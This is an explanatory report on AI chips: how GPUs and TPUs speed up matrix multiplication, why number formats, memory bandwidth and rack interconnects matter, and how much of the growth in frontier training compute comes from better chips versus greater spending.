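# How progress in AI chips feeds into machine-learning capability and the economy

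## What is a specialised AI chip, and how could it drive AI progress?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that is less versatile than a general-purpose one but faster at the huge volume of simple arithmetic needed to train and run neural networks. The best-known examples are Nvidia's data-centre graphics processors (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI trends. Nvidia accounted for about half of these chips and two-thirds of their computing power. Most designers rely on one company, TSMC, to manufacture their chips, and its plants are mainly in Taiwan.

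These chips have made the arithmetic used in machine learning far cheaper, and many forecasts of AI progress assume that its cost will keep falling. Whether cheaper arithmetic leads to more capable AI, and whether more capable AI leads to economic growth, depends on several further steps.

### Neural networks as multiplication

A neural network consists of layers of artificial neurons. Each neuron takes in a list of numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. Training means adjusting the weights until the outputs are useful.

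All the neurons in a typical layer receive the same inputs, so a programmer can write their weights as a table (a matrix) with one row per neuron, and compute the whole layer by multiplying the matrix by the list of inputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons has a million weights, so each example takes a million multiplications and nearly as many additions. Processing 200 examples at once means multiplying one matrix by another, which takes 200 million multiplications. None of those multiplications depends on the result of another, so a chip can do as many at the same time as it has circuits for.

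Most large language models use a network design called the transformer. *Data Movement Is All You Need* (2020), a study of how to speed transformers up, measured a model called BERT and found that matrix multiplications are the most compute-intensive part of training. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) attributes the great majority of the computation to them. After each prediction during training, software works backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. This backward pass takes two matrix multiplications of the same size for every one in the forward pass, so a training step takes about three times as much arithmetic as running the network on the same text.

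An ordinary processor (CPU) can do all this, but slowly. For each calculation it loads values from memory and stores the result, and accessing memory takes longer than calculating. A GPU has thousands of arithmetic units that work at the same time. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, a technical guide for customers, puts the usual number at 2,500 to 5,000 and a GPU's throughput on typical training work at about ten times a CPU's. Each unit still has to read its inputs from small memories on the chip and write its intermediate results back there.

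A TPU avoids most of that memory traffic by wiring its arithmetic units into a grid called a systolic array. The chip first loads the weights into the grid, one per cell. The inputs then stream in from one side. Each cell multiplies the passing input by its own weight, adds the product to the running sum from its neighbour, and passes the new sum along. The finished sums come out at the far edge without any cell having to access memory along the way. This design makes a TPU less flexible than a general-purpose processor, so it cannot run a word processor, for example.

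Google sells TPUs, and its account makes them seem more different from GPUs than they are. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs now contain their own matrix-multiplication units, called tensor cores. *A Computational Model for Tensor Core Units* (2019) describes these as systolic too, though both matrices move through the array, rather than one staying in place. A modern data-centre GPU is therefore a general parallel processor with matrix-multiplication units inside it.

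### Measuring chips

The basic unit of computing is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Multiplying 2.5 by 1.2 is one FLOP, and the 1,000-neuron layer above needs about two million per example. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs each second. One of the two processors on an Nvidia K80, a GPU card that Google had in its data centres in 2015, could reach 2.8 trillion FLOP/s. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train one model. The largest training runs probably passed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of an international scientific review. At full speed, that K80 processor would take more than a million years to complete such a run.

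A number format sets how many bits are used to store each number. Eight bits can represent 256 values and four bits only 16, so shorter formats are less precise but take up less memory. A model with 100 billion weights takes up 400 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at four. Common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to eight or four, and as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles a chip's speed. A FLOP/s figure therefore means little without its number format, and comparing one chip's four-bit speed with another's 16-bit speed unfairly favours the first chip.

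Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that a chip can move between its memory and its arithmetic units. Low bandwidth can leave those units idle, as it did in Google's first TPU. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017) reports that the chip could perform 92 trillion operations a second on eight-bit whole numbers, but could read only 34 billion bytes a second from its main memory. To keep its circuits busy, it had to use each byte of weights about 1,350 times per reading. Of the six Google networks measured, two image networks reused each byte 2,888 and 1,750 times, which was more than enough. The other four reused each byte only 64 to 200 times, so the arithmetic units were idle for much of the time.

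### Training and running a model

A language model goes through two main stages of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large collection of text. For example, training slightly adjusts the model's weights to make "Paris" more probable after "The capital of France is".

Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 25% contributes 1.39 and a probability of 50% contributes 0.69, so lower is better. Researchers often report loss as perplexity, which is the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model just as uncertain. In these two cases, the perplexity would be 4 and 2.

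In the reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it according to how well it did. For instance, it might write a program, which software then runs against a set of tests. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on this second stage. A model can therefore become much better at programming while its pretraining loss stays the same. This is roughly what happened across three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, according to figures in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

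Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a user's question. Training handles big blocks of text at once and is limited mostly by arithmetic speed, whereas a model writing an answer produces one token at a time and is limited mostly by memory, according to *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (2024). Suppose a model's weights fill 100 gigabytes, the chip must read all of them for each token, and it can read 1,000 gigabytes a second. A single user then gets at most ten tokens a second, however fast the arithmetic. Serving many users together helps, because one reading of the weights can serve them all.

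A frontier model is one of the most capable in existence at a given time. GPT-4 was one in early 2023 but no longer is. Lawmakers have needed something easier to measure, so California's 2025 AI safety law, SB 53, sets the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> training operations. *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), a report in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報, notes that efficient training can leave very capable models below this threshold. It cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, including some of the best in the industry.

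### From graphics to data centres

For decades there was little need for specialised chips, because ordinary ones improved so quickly. Engineers could double the number of transistors on a chip without raising its power consumption, a pattern known as Dennard scaling. This ended around 2004. Heat then limited clock speeds, and manufacturers began putting several processor cores on each chip. In *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, Coyle and Hampton (2023) used standard performance tests to show that the time to finish a single task improved more slowly from about 2005, while the number of tasks a machine could complete in a given time kept growing at its earlier pace for roughly another decade. From the mid-2000s, the big gains were in work that can be split into many independent pieces.

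Graphics and matrix multiplication can both be split into many calculations that a chip does at once. In 2012 researchers at the University of Toronto trained an image-recognition network, AlexNet, on GPUs and won a leading competition by a wide margin. The error rate in that competition fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% within a few years. Jouppi and colleagues credit this progress to large data sets and to GPUs that supplied enough computing to exploit them.

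Google considered special chips for its data centres as early as 2006 but decided against them because the few programs that would benefit could run on spare capacity at almost no cost. It reversed that decision in 2013, after projecting that if people used voice search for three minutes a day, the speech-recognition networks would require it to double its data centres. Google designed, built and deployed the first TPU in 15 months, aiming for ten times the cost-performance of a GPU. It used the chip only for inference and bought GPUs for training. Jouppi and colleagues measured the TPU at 15 to 30 times the speed of the CPU and GPU in the same data centres. Google ran these tests on its own workload, with strict response-time limits that suited the TPU and with the GPU's fastest mode switched off, so the ratio would not apply to every use. Later generations of TPU also handle training.

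The market for AI chips grew sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard of industry measurements, shows that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, now has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. The H100 led the 2023 surge and has since become a common unit for comparing computing power (the "H100-equivalent").

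Spending has climbed accordingly. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Their guidance for the full year adds up to $720–740 billion. That is nearly three times the level of two years before, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). These totals overstate spending on chips because they also include buildings and power equipment.

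### The argument in four links

The case for chips as a driver of progress runs as follows.

1. Better chips make computing cheaper.
2. More computing and more data make models more capable.
3. New hardware, and the models it makes affordable, change how people write software and how companies operate.
4. Those changes raise economic output.

Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but the later chip performed seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to Epoch AI. Cheaper computing is only one reason developers use more of it, as they have also been raising their budgets.

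Google's early networks give some idea of the third link. Six of them made up 95% of the company's inference work in 2016, and each took only 100 to 1,500 lines of code, inside applications that could have millions. The networks' behaviour came from trained weights, not hand-written code. When a chip makes such networks cheap to run, a company has reason to replace hand-written rules with trained models and to offer products, like voice search, that would otherwise cost too much.

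In 2023, Coyle and Hampton accepted the first link but doubted that the last one follows from it. They found that the cost of computing kept falling rapidly while productivity growth was weak in many countries, and concluded that computing power was "in no way the binding constraint". They thought the obstacle was the other investments and the reorganisation that companies need before they can profit from technology. Their study predates most of the present boom. The question has since become more pressing, because returns from the fourth link eventually have to finance the first. Chang reports that investors are watching for when the spending will start to generate returns.

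On the second link, the main disagreement in late 2026 is about what has made models better. Epoch AI says "the story is dominated by scale", with training compute for frontier language models growing fivefold a year since 2020. Anthropic's leaders stress algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more capability out of the same computing. According to 自由時報, McCandlish attributes a large part of the recent gains to it. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, argues in Radar Digital's summary that the amount of training compute is no longer enough to indicate what a model can do.

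## Why are AI chips so much faster than ordinary processors, and can the gains continue?

An ordinary processor spends very little of its energy on arithmetic. One ARM processor uses about 250 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) to execute an instruction that adds two 16-bit whole numbers, according to *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a conference talk by Nvidia's chief scientist. The addition itself uses 0.032 picojoules. Nearly all the rest goes to fetching and decoding the instruction and managing the order of execution.

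AI chips are faster mainly because they do more arithmetic per instruction and use shorter numbers. Designers have used up much of the gain from both. Recent generations also rely on larger packages, faster memory and closer links between chips. Peak FLOP/s, the usual measure of a chip's speed, leaves out much of the improvement from these changes.

### More arithmetic per instruction

A GPU handles instructions more simply than a CPU because it does not predict which one will come next. Even so, fetching and decoding an instruction and fetching its inputs takes about 30 picojoules, while a single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5. Nvidia then made each instruction do more arithmetic. One early instruction of this kind performed four multiplications and four additions, which cut the overhead from 20 times the energy of the arithmetic to five times. In 2017 Nvidia introduced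 an instruction that multiplies two 4×4 matrices, using 64 multiplications and 64 additions. The arithmetic takes 110 picojoules, and the overhead is still 30. In a lecture, Dally (2026, *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*) put the overhead in Nvidia's current GPUs at about 11%.

Google's systolic array applies the same idea to a grid of multipliers. Suppose a grid of four cells holds the weights 2 and 1 in its top row and 3 and 4 in its bottom row, and the chip processes two examples, (5, 6) and (1, 2). The first number of each example enters the top row from the left, and the second number enters the bottom row one step later. Inputs move right and running sums move down.

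| Step | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5×2 = 10 | | | |
| 2 | 1×2 = 2 | 5×1 = 5 | 10 + 6×3 = 28 | |
| 3 | | 1×1 = 1 | 2 + 2×3 = 8 | 5 + 6×4 = 29 |
| 4 | | | | 1 + 2×4 = 9 |

The results are 28 and 29 for the first example and 8 and 9 for the second. A processor that fetched both numbers for each of the eight multiplications would make 16 reads. The grid makes only eight, one for each weight and each input.

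A larger grid saves more memory reads. Multiplying two *n*×*n* matrices takes 2*n*³ reads if the processor fetches every number each time it is used, but 2*n*² if the numbers pass from cell to cell. Google's first TPU, which Jouppi and colleagues described in 2017, had a 256×256 grid, for which the count falls from 33.6 million reads to 131,072. The real saving is smaller because ordinary processors also store some numbers nearby for reuse. The TPU's 65,536 multipliers ran at 700 million steps a second, which gives a peak of 92 trillion operations a second, counting a multiplication and an addition at each step.

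Avoiding memory reads matters because they use far more energy than arithmetic. In Dally's figures, which are for an older manufacturing process, reading 32 bits from external memory uses 640 picojoules, while multiplying two eight-bit numbers uses 0.2.

The grid also has a weakness. Parts of it are idle at the start and end of a run, which is why half of the spaces in the table are empty. These idle steps hardly matter when thousands of examples follow one another, but a network with small or awkwardly shaped matrices leaves part of a large grid idle all the time.

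### Shorter numbers

A circuit multiplies two numbers by combining every bit of one with every bit of the other, so halving the number of bits cuts the work to about a quarter. In Dally's figures, multiplying 32-bit whole numbers takes 3.1 picojoules, about 16 times the energy needed for eight-bit ones, and requires a circuit about 12 times as large. The energy needed to move a number falls only in proportion to its bits, so the chip as a whole gains less. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and 2,000 trillion at eight.

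Fewer bits also mean coarser rounding. Dally compared ways to use four bits to represent sizes up to 15. With whole numbers, 1.5 rounds to 1 or 2, an error of 33%. Floating-point formats place their values closer together near zero, which reduces the worst error to 13%. The closer spacing suits neural networks, because most of their weights are close to zero.

Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which followed the H100, added a four-bit format called NVFP4. The format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives, so each group of 16 numbers shares an eight-bit scale factor, which brings the average to 4.5 bits per number. For example, if the largest of 16 weights is 0.12, a scale factor of 0.02 lets 6 represent it. A weight of 0.045 is then divided by 0.02 to give 2.25, which is rounded to 2 and so represents 0.04.

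Designers can reduce the errors further by capping extreme weights. Suppose most weights in a layer lie between −0.2 and 0.2 and a few reach 0.8. Treating everything above 0.2 as 0.2 distorts the large weights but leaves finer steps for all the others. Dally says that with the best cut-off, four bits are almost as accurate as six. He is describing his employer's format, and his comparison measures rounding errors in typical weights, not the test scores of finished models.

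Training is more sensitive to rounding than inference, because each step changes the weights only slightly. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.008, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 has no effect, however often the software repeats it. Training software usually avoids this by keeping a 32-bit master copy of the weights and making shorter copies for the multiplications. Similarly, Nvidia's tensor cores multiply 16-bit numbers but add up the products in 32 bits. Some corrections to the weights are so small that a short format would round them to zero, so the software multiplies all the corrections by a large constant and divides by it afterwards.

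### The memory limit

Like Google's first TPU, a modern chip stays busy only if it uses each byte many times per reading. A formula called the roofline model shows how many:

attainable FLOP/s = min(peak FLOP/s, memory bandwidth × FLOP per byte)

SemiAnalysis' *AI Inference Glossary* defines arithmetic intensity, or FLOP per byte, as how much arithmetic a computation does for each byte it moves. The H100 in Dally's slides performs 1,000 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and has a memory bandwidth of 3.4 trillion bytes a second, a ratio of 294 FLOP per byte. Memory limits the speed of computations with an arithmetic intensity below that ratio, and the arithmetic units limit the speed of those above it.

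When the chip generates one token for one user, it reads every weight and uses it for one multiplication and one addition. A 16-bit weight is two bytes, so the arithmetic intensity is 1 FLOP per byte. The attainable speed is then 3.4 trillion FLOP/s, about a third of 1% of the peak, and doubling the number of arithmetic units would not raise it. Serving 32 users at once raises the speed to 109 trillion FLOP/s, and reaching the peak takes about 294 users. When reading a prompt, the chip can process all the tokens together, so with a 2,000-token prompt the arithmetic units limit the speed.

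Switching to eight bits makes each user's tokens arrive twice as fast, because the chip has half as many bytes to read. The number of users needed stays the same, because the FLOP per byte and the peak speed both double.

In practice, the chip may run out of memory long before it has 294 users. A language model stores intermediate results for all the text it has read so far in a KV cache, so that it doesn't have to calculate them again. Each user has a separate cache, which the model reads for every new token. A model with 30 billion 16-bit weights fills 60 of this H100's 94 gigabytes. If each user's cache takes up two gigabytes, there is room for 17 users. Reading the full 94 gigabytes takes 28 milliseconds, so each user gets about 36 tokens a second, and multiplying by the weights uses only about 4% of the chip's peak computing speed.

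More memory would help, but it is the most expensive part of an AI chip and in short supply. Dally pointed out that designers also have to choose the ratio of memory bandwidth to arithmetic before they know what customers will run.

### Linking chips into a rack

Splitting a model across several chips eases the memory limit, because each chip then reads only part of the weights. One H100 could write at most 57 tokens a second for a single user of the 30-billion-weight model, while eight could in principle write 453. The largest models need several chips anyway, just to hold their weights. Dally estimated in 2023 that holding GPT-4's weights took 20 GPUs.

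Engineers can split each matrix into bands and give one band to each chip, which is called tensor parallelism. The chips must combine their partial results before continuing. Engineers can instead give different layers to different chips, which is called pipeline parallelism. This makes room for a larger model but does not speed up a single token, which still has to pass through every layer in turn. Both methods need fast links between chips because delays at dozens of layers add up.

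Nvidia's NVL72 is a cabinet with 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Packing them tightly keeps the electrical cables short enough to carry 200 gigabits a second. Over longer cables, the signal would become too weak to read. Each of its Blackwell GPUs can exchange 1.8 terabytes a second with the others, twice as much as an H100. The switches that connect the GPUs can add up the partial results passing through them, which Dally said halves the traffic.

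Racks suit the mixture-of-experts design of many recent models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few for each token. A rack can spread these sub-networks over its chips. Operators can also assign some chips to reading prompts and others to writing answers, then expand each group separately. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), an Nvidia blog post, lists both techniques among the reasons for the company's recent gains.

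Some outside evidence suggests that racks help. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a benchmark that replays recorded sessions of AI coding agents to measure how many agents a system can serve at once without becoming too slow. Full racks served more agents than single servers, both per chip and per megawatt, and Blackwell chips did far better than Nvidia's previous generation. However, Nvidia tuned the Blackwell systems itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the older Nvidia chips and those from Nvidia's competitor AMD, and warned that these might have more room to improve. The power figures cover only the GPUs and their memory, so they leave out the electricity that a rack's switches use.

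### Nvidia's thousandfold gain

Nvidia's K20X of 2012 could perform about four trillion operations a second, and the H100 of 2022 about 4,000 trillion. In 2023 Dally divided this gain into four factors. In his 2026 lecture he extended the comparison to Blackwell and found a total gain of 5,000-fold over 12 years. He did not give an exact figure for the gain from larger instructions, but dividing the total by the other factors leaves about 13-fold.

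| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | To Blackwell | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16× | 32× | Two halvings, from four bits to one |
| Larger instructions | 12.5× | about 13× | About 1.1× |
| Manufacturing | 2.5× | 3× | Slow further gains |
| Skipping zeros | 2× | 2× | More, if models can lose more weights |
| Two pieces of silicon per GPU | none | 2× | More silicon, at a higher cost |
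| Total | 1,000× | 5,000× | |

Skipping zeros, or sparsity, means setting two of every four weights to zero, retraining the others to compensate, and multiplying only those that remain.

These totals compare the best case for each chip. The H100 reaches 4,000 trillion operations a second only with eight-bit numbers and a network with half its weights removed. With 16-bit numbers and all the weights, it is about 250 times as fast as the K20X. Dividing the credit among the factors also takes some judgement. Dally counts a fourfold gain for each halving of the bits, from 32 to 16 and from 16 to eight, because each halving cuts the energy needed for multiplication to a quarter, but the H100's rated speed only doubles between 16 bits and eight.

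Larger instructions have the least room for further gains. If overhead now takes 11% of the energy, removing all of it would make a chip about 12% more efficient, compared with an earlier gain of more than tenfold.

Whether number formats can keep getting shorter is more disputed. Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further". Dally thinks chips can go well below four bits, and hinted that Nvidia's coming GPUs will use new methods that he could not discuss. He also noted that compression can store a symbol in less than one bit on average, though this mainly saves memory and does not remove the multiplication. Dally knows designs that outsiders have not seen, but he also has an interest in selling chips. Even if he is right, going from four bits to one allows only two halvings, compared with three from 32 to four.

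Better manufacturing still helps, but less than the names of manufacturing processes suggest. Over these 12 years, the spacing between a chip's wires shrank by slightly less than threefold, while the figure in the process names fell sevenfold, from 28 nanometres to four. Dally expects diminishing returns from now on.

Each piece of silicon in a Blackwell GPU is already as large as a factory can print. The doubling from a second piece is easier to repeat, but it does not improve the silicon itself, so Dally accepts that his figure of 5,000 is "really 2,500". He also accepts that the easy gains have gone, but thinks several more doublings are possible.

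### The accelerator wall

In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff used the data sheets of thousands of chips to separate the gains that specialised chips owed to better transistors from those they owed to better design. They argued that designers can only rearrange the transistors available, so the returns from specialisation will shrink and eventually run out once chips stop gaining transistors.

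AI chips have kept improving since then. In 16-bit arithmetic, without skipping zeros, the speed of Nvidia's leading chip rose from 125 trillion FLOP/s in 2017 to about 1,000 trillion in 2022, an eightfold gain. But its transistor count also grew by a factor of 3.8, from 21 billion to 80 billion, according to Nvidia's published figures.

The extra transistors therefore account for about a factor of four in the eightfold gain, leaving roughly a factor of two for better design, higher power and everything else. The wall is a prediction about what happens when transistor counts stop rising, so these chips cannot be used to refute it.

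Data on more chips show a similar trend. Epoch AI keeps a database of over 180 AI chips, compiled mostly from data sheets. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* (2024) used an earlier version and found that speed at a fixed 16-bit format grew by 36% a year. He attributed this to rising transistor counts, other manufacturing improvements and specialised design, and noted that new number formats and tensor cores brought further gains. Epoch AI's broader measure of machine-learning performance per chip has grown by about 60% a year since 2015.

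Over ten years, growth of 36% a year multiplies speed by 22, and 60% a year by 110. Dally's thousandfold gain equals about 100% a year. The faster rates depend partly on changing the task, since shorter number formats make each multiplication smaller and let the same transistors do more of them. If formats stop shrinking, 36% is the safer guide to future growth in peak speed.

### What peak speed leaves out

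For some kinds of work, chips' performance is improving faster than their peak speed. According to Li's November 2026 Epoch AI analysis, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its eight-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of eight-bit computing power therefore supported about 77% more agent work than a year earlier. The estimate combines chip sales with a new index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Li (2026) introduced the index in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*.

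Agents depend heavily on both. In the coding sessions that Artificial Analysis recorded, an agent takes up to 200 turns. Each request averages 27,000 tokens, and the reply is often only a few hundred. Most of each request repeats earlier text, so a system that has kept the KV cache has little new to calculate. Storing the cache is difficult because long conversations fill a GPU's fast memory, according to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm. Operators therefore have to move caches to slower memory or disks and back. They also try to send each conversation to a chip that already holds its cache.

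An index like Li's depends on the mix of work it assumes. A company that mainly trains models would probably have seen a gain closer to 2.6-fold. Software also adds speed, and Dally said that better code alone made the H100 2.5 to 3 times as fast on a standard set of tests in the chip's first six months.

Even a measured speed can mislead if it is reported without the number of users. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives two results for Nvidia's newest rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72. With 1,536 requests at once, the rack produced 48,929 tokens a second in total but only 32 per user, and one request in ten waited more than nine seconds for its first token. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens a second in total, but each user got 161 and nearly all received their first token within 0.2 seconds.

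Vera Rubin, Nvidia's main new platform of 2026, links 72 GPUs, as did its predecessor, the GB300 NVL72. Nvidia's own comparisons of the two vary widely with the task. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Vera Rubin was up to twice as fast in the industry's MLPerf training tests and did more than ten times as much work per watt when running agents. Three months earlier, Koparkar had reported up to 30 times as much work per megawatt on recorded coding sessions, but that result was still awaiting outside review.

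Google's chips are also becoming more powerful. Broadcom, which produces Google's TPUs, shipped about 800,000 of them in its third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Together they had the computing power of two million H100s. Each TPU therefore matched 2.5 H100s on average, about a fifth more than in the previous quarter.

The training result is the best guide to how much more arithmetic Vera Rubin can do. The agent results also reflect memory, links and software, and the "up to" in them means Nvidia chose the most favourable point of comparison. When the racks are compared at a speed per user that the older one can barely reach, even a moderate improvement produces a very large ratio.

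## How much of the growth in AI computing comes from better chips?

Better chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth in frontier training compute since 2018. Developers got the rest by using more chips and running them for longer. In the wider market for AI chips, growth in computing has also come more from higher spending than from better value for money, except in 2025.

### What goes into a training run

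Four quantities determine how much arithmetic goes into training a model:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved × time

xAI's Colossus, the largest known AI cluster in March 2025, had 200,000 Nvidia chips with a combined peak of 2×10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s at 16 bits, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). Chips spend part of a training run waiting for memory and for one another, so the study assumes they average 40% of their peak. In 100 days, or 8.64×10<sup>6</sup> seconds, Colossus would then perform 2×10<sup>20</sup> × 0.4 × 8.64×10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 7×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) took about 3×10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and two weeks to train, and Colossus could repeat that run in just over an hour.

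### Splitting the growth since 2018

Epoch AI estimated growth rates for three of the four quantities by fitting an exponential trend to each. It used data on AI models that were among the ten largest by training compute when they came out.

Because the quantities multiply, dividing the credit among them requires logarithms. Suppose a company uses four times as many chips and each is twice as fast. Its computing grows eightfold, which is three doublings. Two come from the number of chips and one from their speed, so speed gets a third of the credit. Each factor's share below is its logarithm divided by the sum of all three logarithms.

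| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Logarithm | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91× | 0.525 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71× | 0.425 | 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48× | 0.344 | 27% |

(The shares add up to 101% because of rounding.)

Growth in AI computing also depends on the share of their peak speed that chips achieve. Epoch AI had estimates of this share for only 22 models. They suggest that it grew about 1.1× a year, which would account for 7% of the total growth in computing, but the data are also compatible with no growth in the share.

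The split depends somewhat on which models are included and when the analysis starts. Among the five largest models at each date, the number of chips accounts for 48% of the growth. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raises the growth in speed per chip from 1.4× to 1.6× a year. Training time is the factor least likely to keep growing, since a run that takes too long delays the finished model. Without longer runs, growth would be much slower, because the computing power used in frontier training has grown by only about 2.4× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

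### Why the factors don't multiply to five

The three factors multiply to 3.6× a year, well short of Epoch AI's current headline figure of 5×. One reason is that developers may disclose how many chips they used but not how long they ran them, so each trend comes from a slightly different set of models. For models with all three figures, the product grew by 4.27× a year, close to the 4.17× that Epoch AI found by fitting a trend directly to training compute.

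The remaining gap comes from measuring different models over different years. The 4.17× figure covers large models of all kinds since 2018, including image and game-playing systems, while the 5× figure covers only the five largest language models at each date since 2020. An earlier Epoch AI study, with data up to May 2024, found a similar difference. Compute for frontier models of all kinds grew 4.2× a year after 2018 (90% interval 3.6× to 4.9×), and compute for the largest language models grew 5.0× a year after mid-2020 (3.1× to 7.3×).

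These intervals overlap, and recent history fits both rates. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4× a year would give a largest training run of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, and growth of 5× would give 3×10<sup>25</sup>. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2×10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train. The gap between the rates widens over longer periods. After six years, 4.17× a year gives about 5,000-fold growth and 5× a year gives nearly 16,000-fold.

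If the 5× rate is right and chip speed still grew by 1.41×, better chips account for only 21% of the growth. All these rates are based on outsiders' estimates, and Kaplan has written that public estimates of how much compute was used to train Anthropic's models have typically been too high.

### The largest clusters

In data on AI supercomputers, better chips account for a larger share of the growth. Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers and fitted trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating, between 2019 and early 2025. The 16-bit speed of these leading machines grew by 2.5× a year. The number of chips and the speed of each chip both grew by 1.6× a year, so each contributed about half of the growth.

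Speed per chip grew faster in the leading clusters than the 36% a year that Rahman found for AI chips in general. Pilz and colleagues think this is because those clusters use the newest chips. Their dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, and governments disclose more about their machines than companies do, so the measured trend could change if companies disclosed more of their clusters.

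The hardware cost of these clusters grew by 1.9× a year after inflation, while their speed grew by 2.5×. Speed per dollar therefore grew by only about 1.3× a year, less than speed per chip did, because the chips also became more expensive. By this measure, higher spending produced about 70% of the growth in speed.

More recent figures for single sites show faster growth. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3× a year.

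### What a dollar buys

A chip that is twice as fast but costs twice as much doesn't make computing cheaper. To measure performance per dollar, Epoch AI combined sales and prices for 24 AI chips from 2023 to 2025. For each quarter, it divided the total performance of the chips sold by the total amount spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars, so popular chips count for more. Google's TPU v6e offered almost six times the performance per dollar of an H100 at the end of 2025, but had little effect on the average because it accounted for less than 3% of the spending.

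The study measures performance by multiplying a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in its number format. An H100 is twice as fast at eight bits as at 16, so both formats give the same result. Switching to shorter numbers doesn't by itself raise a chip's measured performance, so developers who can use them may have gained more than the study shows.

On this measure, price-performance grew by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. It hardly rose until mid-2024, when buyers were spending most of their money on the H100 and its close relative, the H200. They were also spending billions on the H20, a chip for the Chinese market with about a third of the H100's performance per dollar.

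The average then rose quickly as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The first widely sold version, the GB200, offered about 1.7 times the performance per dollar of an H100, and the GB300 about 2.3 times. Together they accounted for 20% of spending in the last quarter of 2024 and 79% a year later. Because the rise was so uneven, the 49% figure doesn't reliably describe any single year. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40% a year.

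Peak performance leaves out the memory and communication limits that slow real work, so a developer's gain could be larger or smaller. The study also uses one price per chip for all customers and, except for the H100 and H200, for all quarters, so it would miss a discount for a large customer or a price cut late in a chip's life.

The prices of Google's and Amazon's chips are a bigger problem for comparisons between companies. Both companies design chips mainly for their own data centres, so the study uses what they pay their manufacturing partners as the price, whereas Nvidia's prices include its own margin. If Google sold the TPU v6e for four times what it pays, the chip would offer only about 1.5 times the H100's performance per dollar, less than a GB200.

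### How much of the price is margin

A factor of four is plausible. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, costs about $6,400 to make, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA’s B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*. Memory accounts for $2,900 and advanced packaging, which joins the silicon and memory into one unit, for $1,100. The silicon that does the arithmetic makes up less than 15% of the cost. TechRadar reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, put the price of a Blackwell chip at $30,000 to $40,000, which implies a gross margin of roughly 80%.

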